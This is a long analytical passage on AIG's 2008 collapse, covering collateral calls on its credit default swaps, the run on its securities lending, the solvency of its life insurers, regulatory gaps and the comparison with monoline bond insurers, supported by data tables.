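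| Date | Called by Goldman Sachs | Called by Société Générale | Called by all buyers | Posted by AIG | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 June 2008 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| 31 July | 8.3 | 2.3 | 19.3 | 14.4 | 4.9 |
| 12 September | 9.0 | 4.3 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 September | 10.1 | 9.8 | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| 16 September | 10.1 | 9.8 | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

Goldman accounted for almost half of the total at the end of June and less than a third by 15 September. In late June, Goldman and AIG also agreed to use other firms' prices to narrow their disagreement, and AIG posted about 485 million dollars more collateral as a result. By then, AIG's problem extended well beyond Goldman's low estimates.

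The Congressional Oversight Panel describes a feedback loop in these months. As CDO prices fell, AIG had to post more collateral and report larger losses. The losses made downgrades of its credit rating more likely, and each downgrade allowed buyers to call for more collateral. In May 2008, Standard & Poor's lowered AIG's rating to AA−, largely because of a 5.9-billion-dollar loss on the swaps. One more downgrade would take AIG out of the AA category and below the level at which Goldman's 4 percent threshold applied.

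That downgrade came on Monday 15 September, when Standard & Poor's lowered AIG's rating by three steps to A− and Moody's and Fitch lowered theirs by two. Since Friday, the buyers' total calls had risen by 8.6 billion dollars, more than the 8 billion in cash that AIG's holding company had on Friday. The shortfall almost tripled, from 4.5 to 12.4 billion.

McDonald and Paulson use this jump to show the effect of the rating triggers. The triggers clearly mattered, but the loss of a threshold can't explain the whole jump. Société Générale's calls rose by about 5.6 billion dollars, while 8 percent of its 18.64 billion in swaps is only 1.5 billion. Lower prices for the CDOs, or more complicated terms in the bank's contracts, must account for the rest. Lehman Brothers also failed that Monday, which would have given any bank a reason to put lower values on mortgage securities.

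### Why the calls resembled a bank run

A bank lends out most of its depositors' money and cannot quickly turn those loans back into cash. If depositors begin to doubt the bank, those who withdraw first get all their money, while those who wait may not. Joining a run can therefore be sensible even if the bank might have survived without one.

The buyers of AIG's swaps could not simply cancel their contracts, but they could demand collateral. If AIG went bankrupt, a buyer could keep the collateral it already held, but would have to join AIG's other creditors to claim any it had requested but not received. Each buyer therefore had a reason to demand collateral early and refuse to compromise. Every dollar AIG sent to one buyer also left less for the others. In the same days, banks were returning the bonds they had borrowed from AIG and asking for their cash back.

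Before the run, the buyers had in effect been lending to AIG. McDonald and Paulson point out that 1 billion dollars of collateral that AIG owed on a swap's losses but had not posted was equivalent to a 1 billion dollar loan from the buyer. The same is true of losses below a threshold. In the earlier example, the bank let AIG keep 40 million dollars that AIG would have had to post under a stricter contract. Goldman's 4 percent threshold and Société Générale's 8 percent threshold together gave AIG a credit line of almost 2.2 billion dollars if prices fell far enough.

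This was a poor credit line for AIG because the lenders could demand repayment as soon as AIG's rating fell. AIG therefore lost the credit when it was in trouble, which is when an ordinary company tries to have credit available.

These hidden loans also made it harder to exit the swaps. A seller ending a contract early would have to pay the whole loss to date, including the part for which it had not yet posted collateral. The Panel cites testimony from a former finance chief of AIG's financial services division that AIG did not act to reduce its old positions until the summer of 2008.

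### Why AIG could not find the cash in time

AIG raised 20 billion dollars in May 2008 by selling shares and other securities, and in August it borrowed 3.25 billion for ten years at 8.25 percent. But it had posted about 13 billion dollars of collateral on the swaps by the end of June, and the calls for more were still growing.

Robert Willumstad, who replaced Sullivan in June, looked for help elsewhere. In late July he asked Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, about borrowing from the central bank. By Willumstad's account, Geithner thought such a loan would only make a run by AIG's creditors more likely. In August AIG approached the insurer Berkshire Hathaway about a 5-billion-dollar guarantee for some of its other contracts. The rating agencies had told Willumstad they would wait to review AIG's rating until he announced his plans for the company on 25 September,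 but they downgraded it on 15 September.

AIG had few credit lines to fall back on. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reproduces an August 2008 list of AIG's weaknesses that includes its limited standby credit and the large collateral calls that a downgrade could trigger. By September, new lenders were hard to find. A credit default swap covering 10 million dollars of AIG's debt cost about 300,000 dollars a year in mid-August and about 1.5 million on 15 September. A bank that lent to AIG at an ordinary interest rate would have charged less than other investors did to bear the same risk.

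AIG also could not easily sell what it owned. The parent company could not freely take its insurers' assets, and selling a whole company usually takes months. It could sell mortgage securities faster, but only at very low prices, and a sale would have created the problem that Forster feared in 2007. Once AIG had accepted 60 cents for a security, it would have struggled to argue that similar ones were worth 90, and its counterparties could have justified larger collateral calls on the swaps. Firms that owed AIG money were also "sitting on their hands", as a former executive told the Panel, and were slow to pay.

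AIG had been slow to see this danger. Until 2007, it had no specialised committee for liquidity risk, the risk of running out of cash.

### Should the buyers have waited for actual losses?

After a warehouse fire, the owner reports the damage, and the insurer checks whether the policy covers it and how much repairs will cost. They may argue for months, but the fire has already happened and both can inspect the damage. If a rating agency downgrades the insurer, the amount it owes for the fire does not increase.

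On terms like these, AIG would have owed 15 million dollars for defaults on its swaps in 2008, and its other losses would have come due over several years. In December 2008, the economist Arnold Kling argued on the economics website Econlib that the government should have imposed something similar. Instead of putting money into AIG, it should have told Goldman to stop demanding collateral and wait for actual losses. He compared the swaps to an option sold for a penny. The option might later trade at a dollar, a large paper loss for the seller, and still expire worthless. AIG's chief risk officer took much the same view, testifying that the calls had drained AIG's cash although credit losses were not occurring, and that the CDOs' values could have been expected to recover with time (Lewis 2010).

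Kling was right that a fall in price is not a default, and he admitted he could only guess at AIG's eventual losses, which turned out not to be zero. The case for waiting depended on whether AIG could still pay years later. The buyers had good reason to doubt that, since AIG also owned a great deal of mortgage debt. Collateral protected them against this wrong-way risk. If the government had cancelled the collateral terms in September 2008, the buyers would have had to rely on a company whose losses that year exceeded its equity.

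They had also bargained for collateral from the start. Goldman Sachs points out that its contracts required AIG to cover falls in value, and that when AIG posted too little, Goldman paid more than 100 million dollars for other protection, mainly swaps that would pay out if AIG defaulted. Goldman bought the first of these swaps, which covered 100 million dollars, on the day it made its first formal collateral call. By the end of May 2008 it had 3.2 billion dollars of such protection. One of Kling's readers pointed out that Goldman also had to post collateral on its own deals. If officials had excused AIG alone, they would have moved the shortage of cash to Goldman and any other buyer in the same position.

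The argument for waiting is better as advice on writing contracts than as a plan for September 2008. AIGFP sold some swaps with no collateral terms. Its swaps for European banks, which made up most of the portfolio, had required less than $500 million of collateral by the time of the rescue. The Panel attributes this small sum partly to sounder assets and partly to different contract terms. But a buyer that forgoes collateral needs some other reason to believe that the seller will be able to pay, such as the capital that regulators require of an insurer.

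## Were AIG's regulated insurance companies sound?

AIG's insurance companies, unlike AIGFP, had to hold capital under the supervision of state regulators, and officials claimed after the rescue that this system had worked. In late September 2008 the president of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which the states coordinate their rules, wrote that AIG's 71 state-regulated insurers were "financially sound". Joel Ario, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, called them stable and well capitalised and said that the federal government had stepped in because of AIGFP. Eric Dinallo, who headed New York's insurance department, said that AIG's securities lending alone would not have led to a federal rescue. Peirce (2014) collected and disputed these statements in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*.

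The state officials and the Federal Reserve both had reasons to call the insurers sound. The officials were defending their own work, and the Fed could lend only against good collateral, which in AIG's case included its shares in the insurers. These motives don't make the claim false, and it is fairly accurate for the companies that insured property and liability. It is not accurate for most of the large life insurers, which had lent out their bonds and put much of the cash they received into mortgage debt.

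### How AIG invested the borrowers' cash

Securities lending is supposed to earn an insurer a small extra return at little risk. AIG had done it since the early 1990s and expanded it quickly during the housing boom. McDonald and Paulson report that its lending rose from less than $30 billion at the end of 2003 to $88.4 billion in the third quarter of 2007. Peirce puts the peak at $94 billion in October 2007. AIG's American life insurance and retirement companies accounted for 79 percent of the lending at the end of 2007.

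AIG relied mainly on borrowers renewing their one-month loans. Its guidelines let managers put up to 50 percent of the cash into asset-backed securities in 1999, 66 percent in 2003 and 75 percent from December 2005, the month AIGFP reportedly decided to stop covering subprime CDOs. Nearly all of these securities had to be rated AAA, which reduced the risk of default but not the risk that AIG would have to sell them in a bad market.

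Other lenders were more cautious. McDonald and Paulson compared AIG's investments at the end of 2007 with the average in an industry survey:

| Investment of the borrowers' cash | AIG | Survey average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mortgage securities, other asset-backed securities and CDOs | 65% | 33% |
| Corporate bonds | 19% | 42% |
| Cash and short-term investments | 16% | 25% |

The value of every security in AIG's 65 percent depended, directly or indirectly, on house prices and mortgage defaults. AIG's domestic life insurers also lent out a larger share of their assets than MetLife, another active lender. They had 19 percent on loan in 2007, while MetLife never went above 10 percent.

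AIG Annuity, a company in Texas, shows how dangerous this could be. At the end of 2007 it had lent out about 20 billion dollars of its assets, almost 40 percent of the total, and had 4.9 billion dollars of capital. A loss of 24 percent on the cash it received would have used up all its capital. In 2008 it lost 7.1 billion dollars on its lending, or about 35 percent of that cash.

AIG's executives had discussed the danger. Robert Lewis, the chief risk officer, described a compromise in which the credit committee let the investment department buy a limited amount of mortgage securities if it chose only the best. Kevin McGinn, the chief credit officer, said that some units had listened to his warnings about housing, and he compared those that had not to Nero fiddling while Rome burned.

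### The run on the lending programme

In August 2007, AIG's senior managers became worried about how much subprime debt the programme held. Mark Hutchings recalled that they feared a run and began putting new cash only into overnight deposits. To build up a cushion, they sold securities that would fetch close to what AIG had paid, and they lent out more bonds. The programme therefore reached its peak after AIG had recognised the danger. AIG was partly repaying old borrowers with new borrowers' cash, which the author Roddy Boyd likened to a Ponzi scheme. The comparison is harsh, since AIG had real investments behind these debts, but those investments were losing value while AIG still owed the full amount.

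The borrowers knew that AIG could not easily do without them, and they demanded better terms. AIG soon paid them more for their cash than it earned by investing it. They also gave AIG less cash for each bond. The usual amount was 102 dollars for a bond worth 100, but by September 2008 Credit Suisse gave only 80 and Barclays 73. If AIG failed, Barclays would have a bond worth 100 dollars for the 73 it had handed over. The insurers still needed 102 dollars of collateral to satisfy their regulators, so the parent company made up the difference. By the end of August, the parent had spent 3.3 billion dollars on this and on covering losses from securities the programme had sold, while also meeting collateral calls on the swaps.

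Robert Willumstad, AIG's chief executive that summer, thought the lending programme was more likely than the swaps to cause a sudden shortage of cash. Collateral calls on the swaps depended on the value of the CDOs, but a bank that had borrowed bonds could return them and ask for its cash back for any reason, including its own need for money.

The banks did so in September. They demanded 24 billion dollars between 12 and 30 September, and AIG paid them 5.2 billion on the 15th alone. *The Financial Crisis, Systemic Risk, and the Future of Insurance Regulation* (Harrington, 2009) gives the same total for 12 to 20 September, which would make the run faster. Nine of the twelve borrowers left the programme completely. By the end of the month AIG had used 11.5 billion dollars of the Federal Reserve's loan to repay borrowers. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, the programme's mortgage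 portfolio of roughly 40 billion dollars was then worth about 23.5 billion.

### Eight companies below zero

AIG's life insurers lost about $21 billion on securities lending in 2008. State regulators set an insurer's capital target at 200 percent of a figure called the control level. The regulator may take control of the company if its capital falls below 100 percent of that level, and must do so if it falls below 70 percent.

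At the end of 2008, AIG's largest life insurers together reported more than 600 percent. But that figure reflected over $19 billion that AIG had put into them since mid-2008 and could not have provided without the rescue. McDonald and Paulson subtracted this money for each of the eleven life insurers that took part in the lending and had more than $5 billion of assets. The last three columns are in millions of dollars.

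| Company | State | Share of assets on loan, 2007 | Lending loss, 2008 | Capital with rescue money | Capital without it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| American Life (ALICO) | Delaware | 4.5% | 470 | 4,332 | 3,365 |
| Variable Annuity Life (VALIC) | Texas | 15.1% | 3,563 | 2,940 | −681 |
| AIG Annuity | Texas | 39.7% | 7,109 | 3,242 | −2,806 |
| American General Life | Texas | 31.3% | 3,790 | 2,844 | −240 |
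| SunAmerica Life | Arizona | 27.1% | 2,281 | 4,805 | 3,439 |
| AIG SunAmerica Life | Arizona | 6.1% | 425 | 1,317 | 1,036 |
| AIG Life | Delaware | 23.6% | 870 | 465 | −214 |
| American General Life and Accident | Tennessee | 33.9% | 977 | 594 | −192 |
| First SunAmerica | New York | 30.3% | 654 | 550 | −397 |
| American International Life | New York | 35.1% | 771 | 458 | −343 |
| United States Life | New York | 25.1% | 395 | 305 | −151 |

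Eight of the eleven would have had liabilities greater than their assets, with a combined shortfall of 5.0 billion dollars. Even this estimate may be too low, because Harrington notes that on 1 October 2008 a change in how investment losses could be recorded added about 7 billion dollars to the reported surplus of AIG's domestic life and retirement companies.

Dinallo disagreed. He told the Senate in March 2009 that his department's analysis indicated that the life insurers "would not have been insolvent" without federal help. The department did not publish the analysis, but he presented a summary for the same eleven companies. They began 2008 with $27.1 billion of capital, lost $21.3 billion on lending, and received $5.4 billion from AIG before the rescue, which would leave $11.2 billion.

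Dinallo's calculation counts only the lending losses. The insurers also owned mortgage securities outside the lending programme, and AIG's life insurance and retirement division wrote down its investments by 38 billion dollars that year. His calculation also combines companies that were legally separate. If we repeat it for each company, using figures that Peirce reproduces, AIG Annuity is 635 million dollars short, American General Life and Accident 329 million short and AIG Life 97 million short. ALICO and SunAmerica Life have 85 percent of the total surplus. AIG's own shares made up about 31 percent of ALICO's capital at the end of 2007, so a bankruptcy of the parent would have damaged even one of the strongest insurers.

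### The case for the insurers

AIG's property and liability insurers were in much better condition. Harrington cites a capital ratio of 452 percent for AIG's commercial property and casualty insurers at the end of September 2008. The domestic general insurers accounted for only 3 percent of AIG's securities lending.

Over the weekend before the rescue, AIG and regulators in New York and Pennsylvania worked on a plan to raise cash for the rest of the group by moving 20 billion dollars of municipal bonds from these healthy insurers to the parent. In return, the insurers would have received assets that were hard to sell, including the shares of two life insurance holding companies. New York's governor gave tentative approval on 15 September, but the plan lapsed when AIG could not raise private money to go with it. Peirce argues that the plan would have made the healthy insurers take on the life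 insurers' lending losses.

State officials also replied that they had already begun to shrink the lending. Dinallo said his department's discussions with AIG began in July 2006 and the wind-down started in 2007. Peirce is sceptical, because no written record of the wind-down order exists and Lewis did not remember the regulators playing a part. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that Texas, the lead regulator for AIG's life insurers, had reviewed the lending before mid-2007 without major concerns. Texas raised the matter with AIG in October 2007, and in February 2008 it discussed closing the programme over one to two years.

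The lending did fall, to 69 billion dollars by the end of August 2008. The regulators could hardly have made it fall much faster without forcing AIG to sell mortgage securities at a loss. They also got AIG's parent to promise 5 billion dollars to cover the life insurers' losses, but the losses were four times that amount, and the parent was running out of cash.

A stronger defence is that the run deepened the losses by forcing AIG to sell at the worst time. In December 2008 a vehicle created by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York paid 20.5 billion dollars for the programme's remaining mortgage securities, which had a face value of 39.3 billion. It collected 8.9 billion in interest and principal and sold what was left for 15.1 billion, mostly in 2011 and 2012. It therefore recovered 24.0 billion, 3.5 billion more than it had paid but 15.3 billion less than face value. An insurer that had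 held the securities as long before selling would have avoided only part of the loss.

An investor that could wait even longer might have done considerably better, since investors had written off only 5.1 percent of the securities' original face value by 2014. A life insurer can sometimes wait that long if it buys with premiums from policies that run for decades, but not if it buys with cash from firms that borrow its securities.

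### What a state takeover would have involved

An American insurance company cannot file for bankruptcy. If it cannot meet its obligations, the insurance commissioner of its home state takes control of it through receivership. The commissioner first conserves its assets and then tries to rehabilitate it, perhaps by transferring groups of policies and the assets behind them to other insurers. If that fails, the commissioner liquidates the company and pays claimants in the order that state law prescribes. If the company's assets fall short, state guaranty funds protect policyholders up to legal limits. The funds raise most of their money by charging other insurers after the failure.

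In a version of his study for the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade body that also paid for it, Harrington concluded that AIG would probably have met most or all of its obligations to policyholders without federal help. He called the guaranty funds a "potentially important backup". The figures partly support his conclusion. The eight weak companies had a shortfall of 5.0 billion dollars, less than 3 percent of the roughly 187 billion dollars of assets they held at the end of 2007.

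But a receiver who had to sell those assets in the autumn of 2008 might have found a much larger shortfall. The guaranty funds would then have covered it by charging other life insurers, which were losing money in the same markets, so this was another case of wrong-way risk. Rating agencies had downgraded several large life insurers, and two others, Hartford Financial and Lincoln Financial, later took a total of $4.35 billion in federal money.

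Acting quickly was also difficult because the eleven insurers were regulated by five states, each responsible for its own companies. The Congressional Oversight Panel explains that Texas could coordinate the other states but had no legal authority over them. Dinallo later said that pooling the lending at the holding company had been unwise because it left several states "all somewhat responsible".

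The law also gave borrowers a reason to return their bonds before any takeover. In an ordinary bankruptcy, most creditors must stop collecting their debts, but a bank that has borrowed a bond may keep it in place of the cash it put up. McDonald and Paulson found that of the ten states with AIG life insurers, only Texas had clearly extended this right to insurance receiverships. Texas companies had supplied 58 percent of the bonds on loan. A bank holding any of the other 42 percent could not be sure it would be allowed to keep them, and it could avoid that uncertainty by returning them at once.

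Harrington points out that a company with negative capital might still have paid its policyholders if AIG had moved money from stronger subsidiaries. The three solvent life insurers in the table had 7.8 billion dollars of capital without the rescue. Raising the other eight to zero capital would have taken almost two-thirds of that. Regulators in Arizona and Delaware would have had to weaken companies they regulated, largely to protect insurers in Texas, New York and Tennessee.

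State regulators moved to keep money inside the insurers by ending an arrangement that let AIG's parent borrow from them and demanding repayment of existing loans. This protected policyholders, but it left the parent with even less cash to support the life insurers. The Federal Reserve's loan provided the missing money, and 13.3 billion dollars of it had gone to restoring the life insurers' capital by 30 September.

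### Which activity did more damage?

The Congressional Oversight Panel put more blame on the swaps but acknowledged that the lending shortfall may have threatened the life insurers' solvency. The Congressional Research Service's *Ongoing Government Assistance for American International Group (AIG)* attributes the losses largely to both activities. The swaps lost more money, but AIG needed cash more suddenly for the lending. Borrowers asked for 24 billion dollars in less than three weeks, whereas AIG paid about 17.7 billion dollars in additional collateral on its swaps between the rescue and the end of the year.

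The two problems are hard to separate, because AIG could have repaid bond borrowers by selling other assets if the swaps had not already used up its cash. David Merkel, an actuary who had worked for AIG, tried to separate them by examining the insurers' regulatory accounts. He concluded that without AIGFP and without federal help, some of the life and mortgage insurers would have become insolvent, but the group would probably have survived. His judgement fits the evidence better than the officials' claim. Dinallo may well have been right that AIG would not have needed a government rescue if not for AIGFP, but most of the large life insurers still needed new capital, and in September 2008 their parent could no longer supply it.

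## Why did no regulator make AIG hold capital against the swaps?

Peirce counts more than 400 regulators around the world that supervised some part of AIG, but none set a capital requirement for AIGFP's swaps. Two legal decisions in 2000 had left such contracts outside the rules for insurance and for derivatives. The one agency with authority over the whole group had it because AIG owned a small savings bank, and the agency saw protecting that bank as its main duty.

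### Who supervised what

| Part of AIG | Supervisor | Limits of the supervision |
|---|---|---|
| American insurance companies | State insurance departments | They examined the parent only where it affected the insurers |
| Insurance companies abroad | More than 100 foreign regulators | Each had authority over the companies in its own country |
| The parent, and through it the whole group | Office of Thrift Supervision | It relied on other regulators for the companies they covered |
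| Banque AIG, a French bank that AIGFP owned | French banking commission | It covered AIGFP only where AIGFP's business touched the bank |
| AIGFP, run mainly from London | None of its own | The Office of Thrift Supervision examined it as part of the group |

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency for thrifts, or savings banks, became responsible for AIG in 1999 or 2000, after the group set up a small thrift. At the end of 2008 the thrift had $1.27 billion of assets, about 0.14 percent of the group's total. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, federal law required OTS to protect the thrift and allowed it to restrict the parent's activities if they seriously endangered the thrift. OTS therefore examined the rest of AIG for risks that might harm the thrift. Because the thrift had adequate capital, OTS saw no need for forceful action against the parent.

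The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 also required OTS to consult any other regulator of an AIG company, and to justify further examination, before examining that company further itself. Other agencies supervised companies that held about 85 percent of AIG's capital. This arrangement avoided duplicate work, but AIGFP had no other regulator whose findings OTS could use.

OTS staff told the Panel that they examined AIGFP but that its swaps lay outside their authority. The Panel disagreed and concluded that OTS had "the power and the duty" to spot AIG's risks and make the company reduce them. It quotes testimony from a House hearing in March 2009 that the swaps "absolutely, positively fell within a company that OTS regulated". Scott Polakoff, then the agency's acting director, also testified that OTS should have told AIG before December 2005 to stop selling the swaps and start reducing them, which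 implies that he thought it had the power to do so. But even if OTS could order one company to stop, it had no rule that set capital for every swap.

European authorities might have filled the gap. European Union law required a financial conglomerate to have a supervisor for the whole group, and in January 2007 the French banking commission accepted OTS supervision as equivalent to Europe's own. This exempted AIGFP from British and European oversight except where its business affected Banque AIG. It gave OTS no new powers. AIGFP had sold most of its mortgage swaps by then, so the decision does little to explain how it took on that exposure.

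OTS did look at AIGFP, but late. It began targeted reviews of AIG's businesses in 2004 and adopted a formal plan for continuous supervision in 2006, after AIGFP had decided to stop covering subprime debt. In 2007 it briefly reviewed the swaps, advised AIG to reconsider the assumptions in its models, and planned a closer study for 2008. In March 2008 it lowered its internal rating of the group and wrote to AIG's general counsel about risk management failures. Peirce adds that responsibility for AIG kept moving between divisions of the agency and that the agency had too few suitable examiners.

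OTS also had a chance to see AIG's two mortgage bets together. At a meeting of AIG's regulators in November 2007, Texas officials described the securities lending programme and its $1 billion of unrealised losses, and raised it again with OTS in private. OTS did not follow up. On 16 September 2008, the day of the federal loan, it restricted the savings bank's dealings with the rest of AIG to protect the bank's money.

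### How the swaps stayed outside insurance law

When asked in 2000 whether a credit default swap was an insurance contract, lawyers at New York's insurance department said no, because the seller would have to pay after a default even if the buyer had not suffered a loss. *CDS Are Not Insurance Contracts* (2012), a blog post, reproduces their opinion.

For example, a bank that bought a swap on bonds it owned, then sold the bonds a month before the default, would collect as much as if it had kept them. On the blog's reading of the opinion, a swap that does not require the buyer to have lost money is not insurance, even if the buyer owns the bonds.

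Eric Dinallo, who later headed the department, read the opinion more narrowly. He told the Senate in October 2008 that the department had answered a "very carefully crafted question" about naked swaps, whose buyers do not own the debt, and had not been asked about covered swaps, whose buyers do. But the market treated the answer as a ruling on all swaps, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Dinallo Testifies On Swaps Oversight* (2008). The distinction mattered for AIG because many of its customers owned the debt, including the European banks, which bought protection on loans they held. If New York had treated covered swaps as insurance, sellers there would have needed a licence, reserves and capital.

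The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which Congress passed in the same year, exempted swaps from federal regulation. Dinallo testified that it also overrode state laws that would have barred swaps. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that this deregulation prevented state officials from regulating AIG's swaps, as reported in Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG's Failure* (2011).

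Dinallo evidently thought the states could still act to some extent. In September 2008 he announced that New York would begin regulating covered swaps as insurance the following January. *Default swaps are insurance policies insists Dinallo* explains that firms in the state would have had to buy from a regulated insurer if they wanted protection against a credit risk they already carried. He shelved the plan in November, and Insurance Journal quotes him telling Congress that it would not be "effective or efficient" for New York to regulate only some of these transactions. The courts therefore never had to decide whether the plan was compatible with the Act of 2000. Even if New York had adopted it years earlier, it would have covered buyers in that state, but most of AIGFP's swaps, by face value, went to banks in Europe.

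### How a guarantee removed capital from the banks

Those European banks bought the swaps mainly to reduce the capital their own regulators required. The swaps covered $379 billion of debt at the end of 2007. Under the international rules known as Basel I, a bank with $1 billion of loans might have to hold 8 percent of that amount, or $80 million, in capital. In the Congressional Oversight Panel's example, the bank divides the loans so that an $80 million slice takes the first losses, and AIG guarantees the remaining $920 million. AIG sold these guarantees through its bank, Banque AIG, because Basel I treated a claim on a bank as safer than an ordinary loan.

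The table below continues the example. It assumes that a claim on a bank needs one-fifth as much capital as an ordinary loan and that the bottom slice still needs 8 percent.

| Capital required, millions of dollars | Without the guarantee | With it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bottom slice, 80 million | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Other loans, 920 million | 73.6 | 14.7 |
| AIGFP, for giving the guarantee | – | 0 |
| Total | 80.0 | 21.1 |

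The borrowers are as likely to default as before, but the capital required against their loans has fallen by almost three-quarters. The bank can use part of the saving to pay AIG's fee. It can also use the 58.9 million dollars of freed capital to support 736 million dollars of new loans, at a capital requirement of 8 percent. Edward Liddy, who became AIG's chief executive after the rescue, called these deals a "balance sheet rental".

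On the same assumptions, swaps on 379 billion dollars of debt would have saved the banks about 24 billion dollars of capital. The true figure was probably lower, because 149 billion of that debt was prime home loans, which needed less capital than company loans even without swaps.

Some capital relief for the banks was reasonable, because a bank with such a guarantee loses money on the top 920 million only if losses on the loans exceed 80 million and AIG also fails to pay. The loans also turned out to be fairly safe. The problem was that Banque AIG, the regulated bank that sold the guarantees, passed the whole risk through matching contracts to AIGFP, which had no capital requirement. Each new guarantee relied on the same 95.8 billion dollars of group equity that already stood behind the mortgage swaps and AIG's other promises, and much of that equity was inside the insurance companies.

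AIGFP's other customers were mostly large financial firms that wanted to pass on risks from their own business, including trades with their clients. They too relied on AIG's credit rating.

### The bond insurers, which did have capital rules

Monolines, insurers whose only business is to guarantee bonds and similar debt, sold much the same protection as AIGFP under a state regulator's supervision. Because they are restricted to one line of business, a monoline's failure does not harm car or life insurance customers. The restriction goes back to the Great Depression, when many mortgage insurers failed. According to *The Insurance Industry and Systemic Risk* (Grace 2010), no major new private mortgage insurer opened until the 1950s, when Wisconsin licensed one as a monoline. Other states adopted the same restriction because they remembered the earlier failures, and bond insurers later became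 monolines too.

In the 1980s New York adopted a law, Article 69, for monoline insurers such as Ambac and MBIA. It gave their customers no claim on the state guaranty funds that protect ordinary policyholders. In a 2010 interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Dinallo said that a predecessor had seen these firms making money from their AAA ratings. He noted that the monolines had capital requirements, but he described AIGFP as an "unregulated, non-capitalized monoline".

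Their customers depended on very few companies. In 2006 the five largest firms collected about 90 percent of American premiums for this kind of insurance, including 27.2 percent for Ambac and 19.5 percent for MBIA, according to figures in ProgramBusiness' *NY Insurance Dept to Step Up Oversight of Bond Insurance* (2008).

The capital rules did not keep the monolines away from mortgage debt. In January 2008 MBIA was expecting to report 737 million dollars of losses and 3.3 billion dollars of write-downs for a single quarter, although the investment firm Warburg Pincus had recently promised it 1 billion dollars in new capital. By May the rating agencies had downgraded some bond insurers and threatened to downgrade others. An insured bond usually carries the same rating as its insurer, so a town that had bought insurance to improve its bond's rating could now find that the insurance made the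 bond harder to sell. That month New York's insurance department told municipal borrowers that they could cancel their policies under certain conditions, according to the website InsureReinsure.

Yet the monolines' troubles left time to negotiate, while officials trying to rescue AIG in September 2008 had a weekend to find a solution. During that year Dinallo tried to rescue the monolines through commutation, in which the insurer pays an agreed sum now and the buyer gives up the contract. For example, a bank that expects a monoline to owe it 400 million dollars over the coming years, but doubts that the monoline will last that long, might accept 250 million today. The bank gets money it can be sure of, and the monoline gets rid of a debt that might have ruined it. A bank that can demand collateral as prices fall has much less reason to accept such a discount.

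A licence, a specialised law and required capital evidently did not stop an insurer from taking on too much mortgage risk. Capital helped absorb the losses, but apparently not enough to satisfy the rating agencies. The speed of a collapse depended more on contract terms, because a guarantor must hand over cash as soon as assets are written down only if buyers can call for collateral. AIGFP's swaps for European banks also took little of its cash, and most of them had milder terms and covered sounder loans.

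The comparison is imperfect because AIG also had to repay the banks that had borrowed its bonds. Those repayments would have drained its cash even if the swaps had not required collateral.

### Missing rules, weak supervision or careless creditors?

Walker-Bright and Law blame the absence of regulation, which left no official to check whether the seller of a swap could pay. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also blames deregulation, along with AIG's poor risk management and its success in choosing a weak federal regulator.

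A capital rule would probably have greatly reduced the amount of swaps AIGFP could sell. At the banks' 8 percent, its swaps on 527 billion dollars of debt would have required 42 billion dollars of capital, or 44 percent of the group's equity. The rule would have done less to help AIG meet collateral calls. At 8 percent, the 78 billion dollars of mortgage swaps would have required only 6.2 billion in capital, while buyers had called for 33.9 billion in collateral by 16 September 2008.

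The Congressional Oversight Panel put more weight on supervision, and OTS officials largely accepted the criticism, admitting that they had not understood how complex the swaps were or what the collateral terms could do to AIG's cash. The Panel still doubted that even a better system of regulation would have prevented risks that AIG's own managers did not understand. That may be too pessimistic. An examiner could have found the most dangerous feature of these contracts, without predicting house prices, by asking AIGFP to list the terms on which each buyer could demand cash. AIG's chief executive, by his own account, did not know about those terms.

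Peirce draws a different lesson from the same failures. The life insurers had plenty of regulators and still got into trouble, so she doubts another regulator would have helped. She thinks AIG needed better risk management, and would have learned that from the market if the government had let it fail. The threat of failure does give creditors a reason to be careful, but the monolines' customers, who had no guaranty fund to protect them, kept paying for guarantees from firms that were accumulating mortgage risk. The rating agencies also reacted slowly, and made their steepest cuts to AIG's rating only the day before the rescue.

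Creditors may have been careless because they expected a rescue. Grace reports that Harrington suggested buyers knew AIG's protection was too cheap and bought it anyway because they thought AIG was too big to fail. Goldman Sachs doesn't seem to fit this explanation, because it paid for protection against AIG's own default, which would have been a waste of money if it had been sure of a rescue. The European banks are a more plausible case, since most of them seem to have asked for much less collateral. But they also had a reason to buy whether or not they expected a rescue, because the guarantee reduced the capital they had to hold as soon as they signed it.

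## Whom would AIG's failure have hurt, and what did the rescue cost?

Officials lent to AIG because they feared contagion, in which one firm's distress spreads to others through unpaid debts, forced sales, loss of confidence or withdrawn services. Early on 16 September 2008, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York warned Timothy Geithner in a memo that AIG's failure could do more damage than Lehman's. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, they cited AIG's retail customers, its complex derivatives and the risk of a second, more surprising bankruptcy so soon after Lehman's. They were also unsure how healthy AIG's insurance companies were.

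### The banks that had bought swaps

If AIG had gone bankrupt that day, the banks that had bought its swaps would have had to pursue their unpaid collateral calls alongside its other creditors. They would also still have owned the CDOs, now without protection. The unpaid calls came to 11.4 billion dollars. Six of the 21 buyers accounted for 10 billion of this, and McDonald and Paulson compared each bank's shortfall with its size, in billions of dollars:

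| Bank | Total assets | Equity | Unpaid collateral | Shortfall as a share of equity | Asset sales needed to restore leverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Société Générale | 1,694.4 | 56.0 | 4.2 | 7.6% | 128.1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1,081.8 | 45.6 | 2.5 | 5.4% | 58.5 |
| Merrill Lynch | 875.8 | 38.4 | 1.0 | 2.7% | 23.6 |
| UBS | 1,784.5 | 41.5 | 1.0 | 2.4% | 43.0 |
| DZ Bank | 677.0 | 10.6 | 0.7 | 7.0% | 47.4 |
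| Rabobank | 894.0 | 45.0 | 0.6 | 1.3% | 11.7 |

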